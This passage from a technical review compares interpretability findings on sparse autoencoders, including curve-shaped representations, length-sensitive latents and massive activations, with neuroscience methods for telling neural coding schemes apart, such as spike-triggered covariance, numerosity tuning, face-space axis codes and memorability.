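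The paper proves that an idealised sparse decoder captures a shape if a group of *k* latents spans exactly the *k* dimensions that contain the shape, the reconstruction error is low, and every two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2*k* − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A dictionary that cuts a curve into many pieces usually exceeds the limit, because neighbouring pieces point in similar directions.

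Bhalla and colleagues first trained autoencoders on artificial data made by adding up known shapes. Capture worked best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, some latents were redundant. They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama, usually with 64 to 256 active latents. None achieved compact capture. Rebuilding a shape took well over as many latents as the shape had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to a particular last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

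Bhalla and colleagues use these results to reinterpret three common complaints about sparse autoencoders:

- **Different training runs learn different latents.** There are many equally good ways to cut up the same curve.
- **Steering with a single latent often fails.** Adding one latent's direction can push the vector off the curve, as adding (0, 1) to the point (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 gives (1, 1), which lies outside it.
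- **Single latents are hard to describe.** A latent that covers one piece of a curve makes sense only together with the others.

The first explanation has some support in the paper's data. Latents from different autoencoders generally matched poorly, but they matched well when the researchers compared their activity only on inputs from one concept. The paper doesn't directly test the other two explanations.

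If groups of latents matter more than single latents, researchers need a way to find them. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that gives each pair of latents a positive coupling if they tend to be active together and a negative one if they tend not to be. In a small comparison with three latents for each of three concepts, these couplings separated the concepts clearly, while similarity of direction did not. The method also found a group of latents for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

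### Latents that respond to long vectors

A latent's score depends on length as well as direction, because *w*·*x* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos(*x*, *w*). If the constants are zero, tripling a lamp's vector triples the strength of every active latent, so brightness appears in the overall strength and has no latent of its own. With a negative constant, a latent can detect long vectors. For example, a latent with weights (1, 0) and constant −2 is inactive for the dim red lamp at (1, 0) and active for the bright one at (3, 0).

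BatchTopK makes length more important, because all the vectors in a batch compete for the same places. A vector of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to a latent's weights scores 20, and beats a vector of length 10 with a similarity of 0.8, which scores 8. Naihin and Stambler regard this as a design error, since normalization removes length before the next layer reads the vector. They replaced the score with

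*sᵢ* = *e*^*β* ‖*x*‖^*a* cos(*x*, *wᵢ*) + *bᵢ*

where *x* is measured from the centre *c*, and training sets *a* and *β*. With *a* = 1 this is the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and with *a* = 0 it ignores length. With *a* = 0.26 and *β* = 0, the long vector in the example scores 0.66 and the better-aligned short one 1.46.

Naihin and Stambler trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. They tested the dictionaries on labelled concepts from eight datasets by picking the single latent that best predicted each concept and measuring that latent's accuracy.

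| | Ordinary score | Cosine score, one shared *a* | Cosine score, separate *a* for each latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of *a* | 1 (fixed) | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |
| Share of variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| The same, for sentiment only (one run) | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers matched latents between the ordinary dictionary and the cosine dictionary with separate exponents. Only 8,661 latents in the ordinary dictionary had a counterpart that pointed in a similar direction and responded to the same tokens. Its other 55,789 active latents responded mainly to length, with 86% of their activity falling on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When the researchers used only the matched latents from both dictionaries, the difference in accuracy shrank from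 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points. They concluded that an ordinary dictionary fails to learn many concepts because it uses most of its latents to represent length.

Another of their experiments suggests that this conclusion is too strong. They took an ordinary dictionary trained on less data and, without changing its weights, computed its strengths with the cosine score. Accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost matching the 0.766 of a dictionary trained with the cosine score from the start. Many of the useful directions must therefore have been in the ordinary dictionary already, but the effect of length on the strengths hid them. However, the change also reduced the share of variance explained from 0.709 to 0.599.

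The paper also says that training drives *a* towards zero, which is misleading because *a* starts at zero and usually rises. At layer 27, the average for separate exponents rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, and no latent went above 0.5. These values show how much length the decoder needs to rebuild the vector, not how much the language model uses. When the researchers trained an autoencoder to match normalized vectors instead, *a* became negative.

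The cosine score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models with LayerNorm: Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm preserves some information about length because it subtracts the mean of the entries. But LayerNorm, like RMSNorm, cancels a pure change of length, so the exception remains unexplained.

### Massive activations

A few tokens in a text, such as the first token in GPT-2 Medium, often have far longer vectors than the rest. Early feedforward layers cause this by writing extremely large values, called massive activations, into a few entries of those vectors. These values also attract attention to the tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied their effect in ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single axis, the first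 principal component.

This makes the usual measure of reconstruction quality misleading. If the axis holds a share *w* of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − *w*)

In Qwen2.5-7B, the axis's share of the total variance, *w*, is 99.89%. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the axis unexplained. That fraction is about 890 times the reported error, which is the unexplained fraction of the total variance.

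Massive activations also distort the ranking of latents by importance. Researchers often estimate a latent's importance by setting its strength to zero and measuring how much the language model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on the same activations from different random starting points. They counted a latent as recurring if another dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

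For example, an autoencoder can rebuild (6, 0, 0) with one latent along the first axis at strength 6. It can also use the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at strength 5, because their second entries cancel. Another training run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead, which have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with the first pair. Removing the second latent of the first pair leaves (3, 4, 0), which has a large error along the second axis, where the original vector was zero. The removed latent therefore looks very important, even though the other run doesn't contain it.

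The measurements fit this account. Latents partly aligned with the dominant axis made up about 1% of each dictionary and almost never recurred. Delisle and Tan also took the 50 most important latents and removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside the axis. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

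A penalty on total strength should discourage such pairs, since the pair in the example needs a total strength of 10 and the single latent needs only 6. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. However, it did not produce one latent per axis. The number of partly aligned latents grew from about 65 to 1,307, although most of them now recurred.

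Delisle and Tan's main repair is to subtract each vector's component along the axis, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the component back after decoding. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B's activations with the reconstruction did 44% less damage to its predictions. For an existing dictionary, researchers can instead leave latents that are partly aligned with the axis out of the ranking. Steering with five latents from the original top 50 never switched Pythia-1.4B between "is" and "are" as intended, but steering with five from the filtered top 50 succeeded 32% of the time.

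The repair removes only part of the instability that Bhalla and colleagues attribute to curves. Across whole dictionaries, the share of latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important latents were unstable, but much of the remaining instability could still come from the many ways of dividing up a curve.

Many of the latents that Naihin and Stambler describe as length detectors may also be due to massive activations, responding to a few extreme tokens rather than to length in general. Delisle and Tan found that one axis holds 99.1% of the variance in the same layer of Qwen3-8B, and that the share drops to 2.5% without the 0.8% of tokens that have the longest vectors. The ordinary dictionary's unmatched latents were active on vectors with an average length of 9,689, 48 times the average for all tokens.

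But removing the dominant axis doesn't reproduce the benefit of cosine scoring. In Delisle and Tan's probing tests, which used 20 latents at a time on four tasks, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two papers used different models, tasks and dictionary sizes, so it is unclear why one change helped so much more than the other.

### Whether a dictionary should ignore length

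The argument for ignoring length is that later layers receive only normalized vectors, and that swapping directions between tokens changed Qwen3-8B's output far more than swapping lengths. The cosine score, like normalization, preserves a component's size relative to the whole vector, so it can still detect a scale code. In the example of the neurons that regulate confidence, the final vector changed from (3, 1) to (3, 4). A latent with weights (1, 0) has an ordinary score of 3 both times, but its cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.6. The logits shrink by the same factor as the cosine, so here the cosine predicts the model's output better than the ordinary score does.

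The cosine misses a variable stored only in a vector's length, even when a later layer turns that length into a direction. In the earlier example, a layer did this by adding (0, 5) to the vectors for a dim lamp, (5, 0), and a bright lamp, (20, 0). Before the addition, both vectors have a cosine of 1 with the first axis. With the learned exponent *a* = 0.26, the bright lamp's score is 1.43 times the dim one's, so the exponent compresses the difference in length without removing it.

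Sentiment may be a real case where length matters. Naihin and Stambler also tested a design that computes all strengths from the cosine alone and restores the vector's length after decoding. Its best single latent averaged 0.783 accuracy across the eight datasets, compared with 0.667 for the ordinary dictionary. On sentiment, it reached 0.795, while the design with separate exponents, whose strengths depend slightly on length, reached 0.880, and the one with a shared exponent of 0.26 reached 0.924. This suggests that length carries some information about sentiment, although each figure comes from a single run and the designs also differ in other ways. A probe trained on length alone would test this more directly.

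Delisle and Tan's interventions give a clearer answer for massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, the component along the dominant axis correlated with vector length at more than 0.999. They replaced this component with its average, either over all tokens or for the token's position in the text, and measured the language model's loss.

| Model | No edit | Average over all tokens | Average for the position |
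|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2 and Llama need this component, but its average value at each position is enough, so it carries hardly any information about the particular text. In Qwen2.5-7B, using the average for the position still leaves a large loss, so the model also depends on differences between tokens at the same position. This may be partly because its massive activations aren't confined to the first token. The axis still holds 99.7% of the variance when that token is excluded. The component explained no more than 6% of the variation in prediction entropy in any model tested, so it is at most a weak sign of confidence in the middle layers.

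These results support recording length but keeping it out of the competition between latents. Both the bypass and the design that restores length after decoding do this by passing on one extra number per token. A variable stored in that number won't appear among the latents, so researchers have to probe for it separately.

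## How neuroscientists tell coding schemes apart

Neuroscientists can rarely edit brain activity as precisely as AI researchers edit a network's activations, so they depend more on choosing stimuli that would produce different responses under two possible codes. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. The firing rates of many neurons form a population response, the counterpart of an activation vector. Firing rates are never negative, so a population response resembles the output of a ReLU layer more than a transformer's residual stream.

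### Averages and variances in visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, contains two classic kinds of neuron. A simple cell might respond to a bright bar at one exact place but not to a dark bar there. A complex cell responds to both, because it measures local contrast whatever its sign. The standard model of a complex cell, called the energy model, gives its firing rate as

*r* = (*k*₁·*s*)² + (*k*₂·*s*)²

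Here *s* is the recent stimulus written as a list of numbers, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are lists of weights called filters. Swapping bright and dark turns *s* into −*s* and leaves *r* unchanged.

To find a neuron's filters, researchers show it random patterns and collect those that came just before each spike. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues explained how to analyse such a collection in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (2006). With *N* spikes at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the spike-triggered average is

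*A* = (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*t*ₙ)

For an ideal simple cell, this average recovers the filter. For an ideal complex cell, every pattern that triggers a spike has an opposite that is equally likely to trigger one, so the two cancel and the average is zero. The researchers then turn to the spike-triggered covariance:

*C* = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ (*s*(*t*ₙ) − *A*)(*s*(*t*ₙ) − *A*)ᵀ

This matrix describes how far the collected patterns spread in each direction. If they spread further along some direction than the full set of patterns does, a large component along that direction, positive or negative, makes the neuron more likely to fire. If they spread less, a large component suppresses firing.

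Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, applied both methods to 18 simple and 41 complex cells in anaesthetised monkeys. For each neuron, they showed the monkey a row of bars that randomly turned black or white every 10 milliseconds, for 15 to 80 minutes. They analysed the bar patterns in the 160 milliseconds before each spike.

One typical complex cell had a weak spike-triggered average and two strong excitatory filters in the covariance, much as the energy model predicts. It also had five weaker excitatory filters and seven suppressive ones. Unexpectedly, each simple cell also had one to three excitatory filters besides its average. Someone who computed only the average would have found a clear filter in these simple cells and had no reason to look for more.

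To check the extra filters, the researchers turned them into short movies and played them to some of the complex cells. One cell responded strongly to a movie of its sixth excitatory filter, although the energy model predicted only a weak response. Mixing a suppressive filter into a movie of an excitatory one reduced the response. These tests change the stimulus rather than the neural activity, but they do check predictions against new data.

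The filters don't show how the neuron is wired. Any invertible mixture of them describes the neuron equally well, so the method identifies only the space of patterns the neuron is sensitive to. Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell built from five pairs of similar filters at shifted positions. The analysis returned filters that resembled those of real cells but differed from the ones they had put in.

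The number of filters found also depends on how many spikes the researchers record. Schwartz and colleagues say the typical error in a filter's direction is proportional to √(*d*/*N*), where *d* is the number of entries in the stimulus and *N* is the number of spikes, so halving the error takes four times as many spikes. An earlier study of cats found only two excitatory filters in most complex cells, and no suppressive filters. Rust and colleagues attribute this mainly to the study's smaller number of spikes.

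### The link to linear and quadratic probes

Spike-triggered analysis and probing both compare two sets of vectors. If we label each stimulus by whether the neuron fired, a spike-triggered average that differs from the overall average means that the two classes have different means, and a linear probe needs that difference. When the means are the same, a quadratic probe can use a difference in covariance.

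To apply the ±3/±1 example to a neuron, suppose the neuron fires when a pattern's component along some axis is −3 or +3 and stays silent when it is −1 or +1, with all four values equally common. The spike-triggered average is 0, the same as the average of all patterns. But along that axis, the patterns that trigger spikes have a variance of 9, while the full set has a variance of 5, so the covariance reveals the axis. If the neuron instead fired only at −1 and +1, the patterns that trigger spikes would have a variance of 1, and the axis would count as suppressive. The BlueDot classifier stores "mentions a country" in this second way, as a value close to zero.

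Park, Archer and colleagues, in *Spectral methods for neural characterization using generalized quadratic models*, made the connection explicit by fitting a neuron's response with

*Q*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Cx* + *b*·*x* + *a*

This has the same form as the score of a quadratic probe, although *x* is now the stimulus. For a continuous response *y*, such as a neuron's voltage, and stimuli drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, their estimates reduce to

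*b* = mean of *yx*, and *C* = ½(mean of *yxx*ᵀ − *ȳI*)

where *ȳ* is the average response and *I* is the identity matrix. The linear weights therefore come from the response-weighted average, and the quadratic weights from the response-weighted second moment, a close relative of the covariance.

With a single stimulus dimension, we can check this by hand. If the response is *y* = *x*², the means of *y*, *yx* and *yx*² are 1, 0 and 3. The formulas give *b* = 0 and *C* = ½(3 − 1) = 1, which matches the squared response. If *y* = *x*, they give *b* = 1 and *C* = 0.

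Park and colleagues tested the quadratic model on voltage recordings from a V1 neuron in a cat. Although the neuron was classified as a simple cell, with a mostly linear response, the model explained 55% of the variance in its average response to a new stimulus, compared with 50% for a linear model.

Spike-triggered analysis uses the stimulus to predict one neuron's response, while a probe uses many units to predict a property of the stimulus. An energy code can therefore be nonlinear under the first method and linear under the second. For example, a complex cell squares its filters' outputs, so its firing rate rises with contrast of either sign. A linear probe on complex cells can read that contrast directly, even though a linear probe on the pixels could not.

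### Preferred numbers and rising or falling rates

Monkeys can judge roughly how many dots they see, and neurons could support this in two ways. In a tuned code, each neuron has a preferred number and fires less the further the actual number is from it. In a monotonic code, each neuron's rate rises or falls steadily as the number grows. Andreas Nieder and colleagues found neurons in the prefrontal cortex and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) that *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics* describes as tuned in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar arrangement for character counts, with ten features that cover overlapping ranges.

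The two codes are easy to confuse when an experiment covers a narrow range. A neuron that prefers six items would fire more as the number rises from one to five, so it would look monotonic. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, therefore showed monkeys 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots. The largest number was more than six times the maximum in earlier recordings.

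The researchers placed the dots in the part of the visual field that the recorded neuron responded to. The monkey only had to look at a target on the other side of the screen, which kept eye movements towards the dots from affecting the result. In each block of trials, one number appeared half the time and predicted a small reward, while the others predicted a larger one. The researchers changed which number was common between blocks. If a neuron responded to reward or surprise rather than number, its response to eight dots should have changed too. They also varied the size, density and total area of the dots.

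Of the 57 neurons, 35 were sensitive to number, and for 34 of these it made no difference which number was the common one. Thirty of the 35 responded most to either the smallest or the largest number. In a separate regression on all 57 neurons, firing rates rose significantly with number in 14 and fell significantly in 17. A tuned neuron that prefers a number outside the tested range could also show a steady rise or fall, but it is unlikely that so many neurons would prefer numbers below 2 or above 32.

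This monotonic code is a scale code, but the overall population response changes little as the number grows. From 2 to 32 dots, the 14 rising neurons gained an average of 22.4 spikes per second each, and the 17 falling neurons lost an average of 20.3. The total gain was about 314 and the total loss about 345, a net loss of only about one spike per second per neuron. The number would therefore be hard to read from overall activity, but easy to read by subtracting the falling neurons' rates from the rising neurons' rates.

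The brain may use both codes, one after the other. In two of the computational models that Roitman and colleagues discuss, monotonic units first add up the items, and tuned units then take that sum as input. For example, a unit will respond only to four items if it is excited when there are at least four and equally inhibited when there are at least five. The recordings fit this proposal but don't test whether the monotonic neurons provide input to the tuned ones.

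Researchers can use adaptation to test for a tuned code in people without recording from neurons. Looking at a stimulus for a while temporarily weakens the responses of the neurons it activates. If neurons have preferred numbers, looking at 50 dots should weaken the responses of those that prefer about 50 and shift later judgements away from 50 on both sides. If the code instead uses two opposed monotonic groups, all judgements should shift in the same direction. *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* reports that after people had adapted to 50 dots, they generally underestimated smaller numbers and overestimated larger ones. This supports a tuned code for those judgements, although it can't show where in the brain the code is.

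Comparing neural activity with an animal's mistakes helps to show whether a code matters for behaviour. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, monkeys saw a number of dots on a screen and made that many hand movements. Neurons in VIP were tuned both to the number shown and to the number of movements the monkey was about to make. When a monkey made too many or too few movements, the population response reflected the error, which would not have happened if the neurons had encoded only the number of dots.

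### Distance from an average face, or position along an axis

Researchers often treat faces as points in a face space centred on the average face. Distinctive faces lie further from the centre. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* explains that moving a face directly away from the centre produces a caricature, and moving it through the centre to the other side produces an anti-face with the opposite features.

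Researchers can use these artificial faces to tell three codes apart. Suppose a face space has two dimensions and Anna's face is at (1, 0). One neuron might respond to position along the first axis, another to distance from the average face, and a third to similarity to Anna's face. The table gives their responses. The third neuron's response to a face at distance *d* from Anna's is *e*^(−*d*²). The first neuron's response is measured relative to its baseline rate, so it can be negative.

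| Face | Position | Axis | Distance from average | Similarity to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average face | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Anna | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Caricature of Anna | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Anti-face of Anna | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Another face | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |

A caricature distinguishes the third neuron from the other two because it lowers the third neuron's response and raises theirs. Distinguishing the axis neuron from the distance neuron requires an anti-face or a face in another direction in face space.

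Giese and Leopold (2005) tested two models against recordings from inferotemporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway with many face-selective neurons. A model in which neurons respond to a face's deviation from the average face fitted better than one in which they respond to its similarity to stored examples. In recordings published the following year, which used photo-realistic faces with varying amounts of identity, neurons in the front part of this area were most often tuned around the average face.

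In 2017 Chang and Tsao proposed an axis code instead. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes it as

*r* = *c*·*f* + *c*₀

where *f* lists a face's features, *c* gives the neuron's preferred axis and *c*₀ is a constant. Some of the features describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others describe the texture of the face once shape has been removed. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* puts the number of axes at about 50.

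The code predicts that changing a face at right angles to a neuron's axis will not change the neuron's response, a property that *Simple and complex cells revisited* calls flat tuning. A neuron with the axis (1, 0) would respond equally to (1, 0) and (1, 5), however different the two faces look. A neuron tuned to distance or to a particular face would respond differently to the two.

The axis code is also a linear representation in the sense used for language models, because each feature adds its own direction to the population response. A linear probe can recover all the features if these directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as features.

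An axis code could still look like a distance code if researchers average over faces. Suppose the axis neuron in the table has a baseline of zero. Its rate can't be negative, so it responds to Anna with 1 and to the anti-face with 0, an average of 0.5. For the two caricatures at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the average rises to 0.75. The average grows with distance from the centre even though the neuron responds only to position along its axis. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to compare each neuron's responses to faces in different directions.

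In *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected to the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code". They argued that the rival idea of one neuron for each familiar face was a straw man, and that researchers had long suspected a population code. They objected more to the claim's novelty and reach than to the finding of flat tuning. Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to very different pictures of one person, such as Jennifer Aniston, so the code may become more categorical after inferotemporal cortex.

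Axis codes also occur in people. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports them in 41% of the visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right. One of these axes ran from natural to artificial objects.

A neuron's axis can change within a fraction of a second. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* found that monkey face cells at first encode faces along the same axis they use for other objects, then switch to a different axis about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. Averaging over the whole response would blend the two axes into one that the neuron never uses.

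### Response size and memorable images

People tend to find the same images easy or hard to remember. In *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability*, Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues (2019) proposed that inferotemporal cortex represents what an image shows by the direction of the population response, and how memorable the image is by the response's length.

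Two monkeys looked at images for 400 milliseconds each and reported whether they had seen them before. A model built to predict human memory gave each image a memorability score, and the monkeys also recognised images with higher scores more reliably. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes in an 80-millisecond window and calculated the length of the population response as √(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + …), where *r*₁, *r*₂, … are the counts. Across 107 images and 707 recorded units, the correlation between length and memorability was 0.68. It was 0.62 when images of faces and bodies were excluded. The correlation was about the same for new images (0.62) as for repeated ones (0.58).

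The 107 images are composites. Each recording session captured only about 26 units and used its own images, so the researchers grouped images with similar scores from 27 sessions and treated each group as one image. This averages out much of the difference between individual images, and the correlation for a single image would probably be lower. The direction of a composite response also doesn't correspond to any one image, so this analysis can't test the proposal that direction represents content.

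*Resolving a paradox about how vision is transformed into familiarity* replicated the finding in new recordings, pooled in a similar way. For repeated images, the correlation between memorability and average firing rate was 0.56.

A linear probe would detect this code, because firing rates can't be negative and their sum therefore roughly measures the length of the population response. Jaegle and colleagues also found that memorability correlated strongly with average firing rate. Other researchers had already decoded memorability from human brain scans with linear methods, a result that could have suggested a directional code. Representational similarity analysis, a popular way to compare population responses, usually begins by scaling them to the same length, which removes the memorability signal.

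The length of the response vector can't represent memorability alone, because it also changes with familiarity. Seeing an image a second time reduced the response by about 6%, while memorable images produced larger responses. If the brain recognised familiar images by their smaller responses, it should find the most memorable ones hardest to recognise, when they are in fact the easiest. The replication study reports that this conflict disappears in the hippocampus, a region central to memory.

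The researchers also tested artificial networks trained to classify objects and scenes but not to remember them. More memorable images again produced longer activation vectors, and the correlation generally grew in deeper layers. In the main network, the correlation was higher at every layer than in an untrained copy. Training a network to classify images can therefore make vector length vary with memorability. But the researchers didn't test what happens when vector length is changed, so these results don't show that the networks or the monkeys use it to remember anything.

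### Do neurons fall into types?

Researchers use the tests above to find out what one neuron or one population response encodes. They also want to know whether neurons divide into groups with different functions. For example, one group might respond only to sounds and another only to the animal's choice. Alternatively, each neuron might respond to its own combination of variables, which is called mixed selectivity.

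To test whether neurons fall into types, researchers describe each neuron by how strongly it responds to each variable and treat those numbers as the coordinates of a point. If there are types, the points should form clusters. Each of these clusters contains neurons, whereas each cluster in a categorical code contains population responses to one value of a variable.

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, studied the posterior parietal cortex of rats that judged whether flashes or clicks came at a fast or slow rate. They measured the angle between each neuron's list of responses and those of its nearest neighbours, then compared these angles with those expected for random directions. If the neurons had fallen into distinct types, the measured angles would have been smaller. The researchers found no such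 difference, and many neurons responded to both the kind of stimulus and the rat's choice.

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. Their rats made decisions based on both an uncertain perception and rewards of different value. The researchers clustered neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex without using a model of the decision, and found distinct groups. Each group's responses turned out to match one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons that project to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, mainly encoded one variable, the overall value of the choice. This anatomical link is important because it doesn't depend on the clustering method.

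The two studies are compatible because they examined different brain areas and tasks. Neurons with different functions can also respond alike in a small set of situations, so a task with few variables may not distinguish types of neurons that one with more variables would.

Neither result determines what a linear probe can read. Suppose one neuron encodes a sound *a* and another encodes a choice *b*. If two mixed neurons instead encode *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, half the sum of their rates gives *a* and half the difference gives *b*. The probe works equally well in both cases, with different weights. Cluster tests are therefore about single units, as is Nalagatla's claim that each dimension of a language model's vectors has its own meaning.

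### Order in monkey memory

Small recurrent networks that repeat a list can store each token's position as scale, while larger ones tend to use separate subspaces. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) looked for the corresponding code in monkeys. The monkeys watched a sequence of locations light up, waited, and then reproduced it. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons with calcium imaging, which detects activity through changes in fluorescence.

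During the wait, the population response was approximately a sum of parts, one for the first location, one for the second and so on. Each part lay in its own low-dimensional subspace, which the researchers called a rank subspace. This description also worked for sequences they had not used to find the subspaces. The neurons that contributed to different ranks overlapped heavily, even though the subspaces were separate.

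A probe can distinguish this code from a pure onion representation, in which an item's rank in the sequence affects only scale. Suppose the network or brain stores location A as (1, 0) and location B as (−1, 0) when they come first. In an onion representation, they might become (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) when they come second, so a probe with weights (1, 0) still separates them. With separate subspaces at right angles, they might become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the same probe gives both a score of zero. A probe trained on one rank and tested on another should therefore succeed with an onion representation and fail with separate subspaces.

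### Phoneme position in human auditory cortex

Momeni and colleagues tested for the first of these codes in people. Their earlier experiments on a word-repeating network had suggested that position changes both the size and the angle of a phoneme's vector. They used recordings from 20 epilepsy patients who listened to 152 short sentences while electrodes in their brains monitored their condition. The analysis covered the superior temporal gyrus, an area that processes speech, where 59 of 108 electrodes, from only nine of the patients, responded to the sentences.

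The researchers measured high-gamma activity, fast electrical fluctuations that roughly reflect how strongly nearby neurons are firing. They averaged it over each phoneme to get a vector of 59 numbers, then subtracted the previous phoneme's vector. The length of this difference shows how much the response changed, and they had used the same kind of measure in their network.

Across 1,110 responses, the change tended to be smaller at later positions in the word, with a rank correlation of −0.38, so position accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranks. Its direction depended on the kind of phoneme. Two consonants or two vowels tended to produce changes in slightly similar directions, while a consonant and a vowel produced changes nearly at right angles.

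Predictability could have caused the decline in size. After the first few sounds of a word, fewer continuations remain possible, and the auditory cortex responds less to sounds it can predict. Momeni and colleagues measured how surprising each phoneme was as

−log₂ P(phoneme | earlier phonemes in the word)

using a pronunciation dictionary. If half the words that begin with the same sounds continue with this phoneme, its surprisal is 1 bit, and if one in eight do, it is 3 bits. The researchers then divided the phonemes into four groups by surprisal. The change shrank with position in every group, except for a rise at the fourth position among the most surprising phonemes. Predictability within the word is thus unlikely to be the whole explanation. The measure ignores the rest of the sentence, however, which also helps listeners to predict words.

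The decline could also come from the brain's response to the start of a sentence. The auditory cortex responds strongly when speech begins, and if this response fades during the first word, later phonemes in that word would produce smaller changes. The researchers say they excluded the first word of each sentence for this reason, along with the first phoneme of every word. But the sentences contain 1,618 phonemes in 508 words, and removing one phoneme per word leaves exactly the 1,110 they analysed. Either those totals omit the first words, or the analysis included them. Repeating the analysis without the first words would show whether the decline remains.

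Momeni and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational. It suggests that the size of the response carries information about position, but not that the rest of the brain uses that information. They could not test for the rotation they had found in the network, because that would require many repetitions of the same phoneme at several positions.

The measurement also leaves open whether the cortex stores phonemes in this way. An onion representation would have to retain a word's earlier phonemes. But the activity would also change less from one sound to the next if the area responded less to each new sound and kept no record of the earlier ones. To tell these apart, researchers could try to decode a word's first phoneme from the activity during its last.

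## Mistakes neuroscientists found in tests of coding schemes

Neuroscientists have mistaken one code for another several times, and some of the resulting disputes lasted for years. For example, averaging can make sudden jumps look like a gradual rise, and the choice of stimuli can make another code look like a magnitude code. Most of these mistakes have a counterpart in research on artificial networks.

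### Averaged steps that look like ramps

Averaging firing rates over many trials can make a categorical code look like a scale code. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seem to change their firing rates gradually. The usual explanation is a scale code, in which the rate tracks the evidence so far and the monkey decides when the rate reaches a threshold. But the gradual change appears in averages over many trials. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second on each of four trials, after 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds. The average climbs from 10 to 15, 20, 25 and 30, and with more trials it becomes a smooth ramp, even though the neuron has only two states, as in a categorical code.

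Latimer, Yates and colleagues tested this possibility on 40 LIP neurons whose average responses ramped (*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, 2015). They fitted two models to the spikes from single trials. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk until it hits an upper bound, with a steady drift that depends on the strength of the motion. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an "undecided" level and jumps once, at a random time, to a high or low level.

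The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six. The stepping model also better predicted how the variance between trials changed over time (R² = 0.40). The ramping model's R² was −0.49, which is worse than assuming a constant variance. Neither model used the monkey's choices, but the direction of the inferred jump predicted them better than the number of spikes did.

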